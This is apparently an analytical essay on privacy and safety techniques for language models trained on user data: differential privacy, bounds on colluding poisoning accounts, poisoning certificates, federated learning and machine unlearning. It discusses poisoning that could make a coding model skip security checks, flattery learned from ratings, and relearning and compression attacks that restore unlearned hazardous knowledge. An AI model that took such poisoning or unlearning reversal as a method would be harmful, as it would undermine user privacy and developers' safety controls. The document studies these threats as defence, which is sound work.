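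User-level differential privacy protects all of a user's data as a single unit. In one version, the program samples users instead of emails, averages the gradients from several of each user's emails, and clips the average once. In another, it caps the number of emails per user and adds enough noise to mask them all. Chua and colleagues tested a cap of ten emails per user on GPT-2, a small model. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. It rose from 19.5 without differential privacy to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1, so the private models were much worse at predicting emails.

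Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to make such training practical for larger models in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. Ganesh and Charles (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that earlier calculations greatly overestimated the noise needed. Under the new analysis, the privacy guarantee weakens almost in proportion to the number of examples per user, rather than exponentially as in the older analysis. In their tests on a model with 350 million parameters, private fine-tuning was still better than no fine-tuning.

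A user-level guarantee for the woman's account would cover her brother's letter, since it reached the provider through her. But if his mother and two cousins also discuss his illness with the assistant, his diagnosis is in four accounts, which at ε = 1 could together change the probability of a result by a factor of 55 (e⁴). The provider cannot easily treat him as a separate unit for the guarantee, because it would have to find every conversation that mentions him.

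### A limit on colluding accounts

The same calculation limits what attackers can do. Suppose k accounts submit hostile ratings. Let D₀ be the training data without them, D₁ the data with one of them, and so on up to Dₖ. Each data set differs from the next by one user, so the definition applies k times. Leaving out δ,

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ O] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ O].

The attackers can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose the bad outcome is a coding model that usually skips a security check, and honest data alone would produce such a model 1% of the time. The table gives the highest probability the bound allows.

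| Hostile accounts | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 2.7% | No useful bound |
| 20 | 7.4% | No useful bound |
| 50 | No useful bound | No useful bound |

With ten accounts and ε = 1, the factor is about 22,000, which multiplied by 1% is far above 100%. An attacker would need twenty accounts to submit 200 poisoned ratings under a cap of ten per account. Including δ adds δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), which for ten accounts at ε = 0.1 is about 16δ and negligible if δ is one in a billion.

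The attack could fail even without a useful bound, since the formula covers the worst case and the noise may still stop a real attacker. But ε = 0.1 per user is much stricter than the guarantees of recent language models, which typically have ε between 1 and 8 and often protect only a single training example rather than all of a user's data, so a provider could seldom prove a useful bound for a group of any size.

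Differential privacy limits both leakage and poisoning because each depends on a few people's data having a large effect on the model. It does not enforce purpose limitation. A provider could train a model on a million family letters with strong differential privacy, learn how frightened people write, and use the model to sell them supplements. Differential privacy also would not stop a million honest thumbs-up ratings from making an assistant more flattering, because it is designed to preserve what many people's data have in common. The guarantee covers only what the finished model reveals, so reviewers could still read the letters.

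### The cost in accuracy

Google's VaultGemma, with a billion parameters, is the largest test so far of training a language model privately from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and 6.0 for the largest GPT-2, from 2019. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, it scored 39.1, below Gemma 3 (61.0) and GPT-2 (47.9). Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy does not account for the whole gap.

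In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. When Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million random training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately.

Most random passages, however, occur only once. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model trained similarly. This is consistent with the guarantee, which treats each copy of a document as a separate unit, because Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times.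 For a one-sequence document with seven copies, the simple group bound gives a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A family that forwards the brother's letter to several relatives could weaken his protection in the same way.

Private training also makes models less factually accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the individual claims. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. They separately taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without private training, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. With private training at ε = 13 or below, it did not learn even facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes.

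A privacy guarantee is partly meant to keep a model from learning rare facts, such as the brother's diagnosis. But the models filled the gaps with false statements, because the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including false ones. Private fine-tuning did little harm to what a model had already learned from public text.

A provider that learns from its users would more likely add privacy protection during fine-tuning, where it can reduce performance much less. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers to problems, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 8 for each problem. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the program combined their gradients before clipping so that the extra answers did not weaken the guarantee. Private training kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from ordinary training on two sets of maths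 problems, but only 45% on common-sense questions. On one of the maths sets, adding enough noise for ε = 1 lowered the score by at most a further 1.2 points.

These results are encouraging, but the maths improvements were only about three points to begin with, and the tasks had answers that a program could check. The guarantee also applies to each problem separately, not to everything one person supplied. By the simple group bound, ten problems from one person at ε = 8 would give a factor of e⁸⁰, which is no protection. *DP-SelFT* (2026) is less optimistic about the field and describes private fine-tuning as still often losing substantial performance.

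### Certificates against attackers who adapt

An attacker who can use each new release may change tactics after seeing what worked. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates, or proven upper limits, for the damage such an attacker can do. In its model, each new data point has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker, who can see the system's whole history and choose the most harmful point allowed.

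Let θ be the model's current weights, θ′ the weights after the next update, z the attacker's data point and ℓ(θ) the harm the model does. The researchers assign a number λ(θ) to every possible state of the model and prove that

long-run average harm ≤ max over θ and z of [ E(λ(θ′)) − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ) ],

where E is the average over chance. The proof works because the changes in λ largely cancel out over many updates, leaving only the harm. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, so the remaining task is to find one that makes the limit low.

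Bose and colleagues could do this efficiently when estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which decide by adding up weighted features. They also tried it on a linear reward model that scored answers for helpfulness. In tests on images with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the certificate allowed. They leave deep learning to future work, so no provider can yet get such a certificate for a large assistant. The certificate also assumes a fixed share of hostile data, and an attacker who opens enough accounts would exceed that share.

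### Federated learning moves the data

In federated learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2016, the training data stay on users' devices. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model and sends it out again. A provider could then truthfully promise that a user's messages never leave her phone.

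That promise covers where the data are kept, but not what the model learns from them. If each phone computes one gradient and the server averages them, the result is the same as if the server had computed the average from all the data itself. Either way, the shared model could learn the brother's diagnosis or a habit of flattery. Truong, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning*, add that attackers can extract personal information from the changes the phones send, so a service that uses federated learning does not automatically comply with the GDPR. Poisoning may also be easier under federated learning, because the server cannot inspect the data behind a suspicious change.

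Developers often combine federated learning with user-level differential privacy. The limit on what the model learns then comes from the clipping and the noise. Federated learning protects users less when an assistant reads email on the provider's own servers, because the email has already left the phone.

### Retraining without the deleted data

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Machine unlearning began largely as an attempt to extend that right to trained models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of the term. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, while suppression makes the model less likely to produce certain outputs.

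The surest way to remove a letter from a model is to delete it from the data set and train a new model from scratch, so that nothing in the new weights can come from that copy. But repeating the entire training for every request can be prohibitively expensive for a large model.

Sharded training, known as SISA, reduces the cost. The provider divides its users into groups, or shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. When a user asks for deletion, the provider retrains only the model for her shard. If a full training run costs $10 million and there are 20 equal shards, one deletion costs $500,000. The provider can save more by adding each shard's data in ten slices and keeping a copy of the model before each addition. It can then restart from the copy made just before her data was added. If every stage trains on all the slices so far, this reduces the average cost of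 a deletion to about $350,000.

The saving shrinks when many people ask at once. If n requests fall at random among S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S · [1 − (1 − 1/S)ⁿ].

If the data is split into 20 shards, ten deletion requests affect about eight of them, and retraining those without slicing costs $4 million. A hundred requests affect nearly all 20, so the provider saves little compared with retraining everything. With 1,000 shards, a hundred requests would affect about 95 and cost $950,000, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data, and the provider would have to run all 1,000 models to answer one question.

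Sharding is more practical if the provider keeps a base model that contains no user data and trains only a small adapter on each shard. The provider has to plan for this before training because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, developers cannot apply such methods to a model they have already trained in the ordinary way. Sharding works best for someone whose data are all in one shard. The brother's illness might appear in his sister's shard, his mother's and a cousin's, and the provider would have to find and retrain all three.

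### What removal does not achieve

Bogen and colleagues argue that even perfect removal would not do what many policymakers expect, because a model can produce information that was not in its training data by generalising from similar cases. If a provider deleted everything about the brother and retrained the model, a user who entered the brother's age, town and clinic might still get a correct guess about his illness, because the model has learned about similar patients.

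Suppression has the opposite weakness, because a filter could stop the assistant from mentioning the illness while the letter's influence remained in the weights. That would not satisfy a law that required removal. Either approach can also cause unintended damage, such as worse answers to seemingly unrelated questions. Neither controls what people do with a model's outputs, so a provider could delete every letter on request and still use the model for a purpose it never declared.

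The researchers doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, though they accept that it can help. Their doubt seems fair, but removal is still worthwhile. A person may care about having her letter removed from a training set even if a model could still guess some of what she wrote. The researchers' argument is strongest against a provider that offers unlearning as a complete answer to a complaint about what its model says.

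### How unlearned material returns

Because retraining is expensive, most methods for large models try to approximate its result. A typical method trains the finished model to do badly on the material it should forget while keeping its performance on other text. The model then stops giving the unwanted answers but often still contains the information.

Researchers can check this by retraining the model on half of the forgotten facts and asking about the other half. If the second half were gone, training on the first half should not bring it back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which leading methods failed this test, with more than 88% of the knowledge returning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities.

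This result is especially awkward for continual learning because a provider that keeps learning from its users does the retraining itself, whereas in the experiments an attacker does it. The provider could make the model unlearn the brother's letter in good faith, then partly restore it by training on other people's recipes and cover letters.

Compression can have the same effect. Providers often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both numbers round to 0.5 and compression cancels the change. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls this one of the easiest attacks, because it needs neither special prompts nor the forgotten data.

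The same paper proposes a method meant to survive four-bit compression, and reports that memorisation stayed low. This was true for a set of books, but on a set of news articles the score for word-for-word memorisation rose from 1.1 to 5.8 after compression, and the score for knowledge of the articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. *TULIP* (2026) reports another new method that withstands eight-bit compression but weakens at four bits.

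### The best results of 2026

The strongest resistance to retraining in recent work comes from *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026). *RepSelect* found that earlier methods mostly change the parts of a model's internal activity that vary most across the material to forget. Those parts also handle ordinary text. In a set of biological hazards, for example, they correspond to words such as "virus" and "the". Editing them therefore harms the model's general abilities. An attacker's retraining mostly changes the same parts, so it easily reverses the edit.

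RepSelect breaks the planned weight change into separate directions, ranks them by size, and shrinks the largest. It multiplies the component along direction i by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the size of direction i and λ_min is the smallest size among the top 512. The remaining change falls mostly on features specific to the material to forget. Of the change that earlier methods made within the leading directions, 33% to 41% fell in the top 50, close to the attacker's 34%, compared with about 6% for RepSelect.

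Sondej and colleagues tested three models, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, on five kinds of material, including facts about real people and a tendency to flatter users. After an attacker retrained the models for ten passes, the probability of the unwanted answers was still lower than in the original model, and the drop was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five earlier methods. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

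This is real progress, and the result on flattery matters for providers that train on ratings. But the multiples exaggerate the improvement, because the earlier methods sometimes kept almost no effect after the attack, so an effect 40 times as large may still be modest. The facts about people also came from the models' original training, where many documents probably repeated them. A single letter from a recent update may be easier to remove, but nobody has shown that here. Even if the method resists known attacks, it doesn't guarantee that the letter is gone.

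### What a regulator could check

| Method | What developers can prove | What they can only test | What a regulator could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | An upper limit on the influence of each unit of data | How much the model reveals in practice | The unit, the noise, the code and the number of releases |
| Certificates against poisoning | A limit on long-run harm, for simple models | Resistance in large language models | The assumed share of hostile data |
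| Federated learning alone | Nothing about what the model learns | Leakage from the devices' updates | Where the data are, and whether the provider adds noise |
| Full or sharded retraining | That the deleted copies did not affect the new weights | Whether the model can still infer the information | Lists of data, shard assignments and training logs |
| Approximate unlearning | No general guarantee for large language models | Whether the material returns | Test results for every release |

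In the work by Zhao and colleagues, ε follows from the sampling rate, the noise level, the number of rounds and δ, so a regulator could easily recalculate a provider's claimed value with free software. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes one such set of tools, which also includes tests for auditing a model during training. It is harder to confirm that the program did what the provider says, for example that it clipped gradients by user and not by message. The provider must also keep the random numbers behind the noise secret, since anyone who had them could subtract the noise. The stated ε usually leaves out any trial runs on the same data that the provider used to choose its settings.

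Attacks on the finished model can disprove a privacy claim but not establish one. VaultGemma's results depended heavily on which passages the testers chose, so a regulator should choose them itself. It should also run tests of unlearning on the compressed version that people use, and repeat them after each update. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) sensibly counts forgotten material as having returned only if its scores changed more than scores on comparable other material. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) found that some common measures shift under compression alone, so the choice of measure matters too.

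To check retraining, the inspector mainly needs good records. A coded link between chats and accounts, the kind that helps trace hostile ratings, would also let the provider find a user's chats when she asks for them to be removed. The inspector could then follow a sample of deletion requests through to the new weights. The brother has no account, so the provider would still have to search everyone else's conversations for his name.
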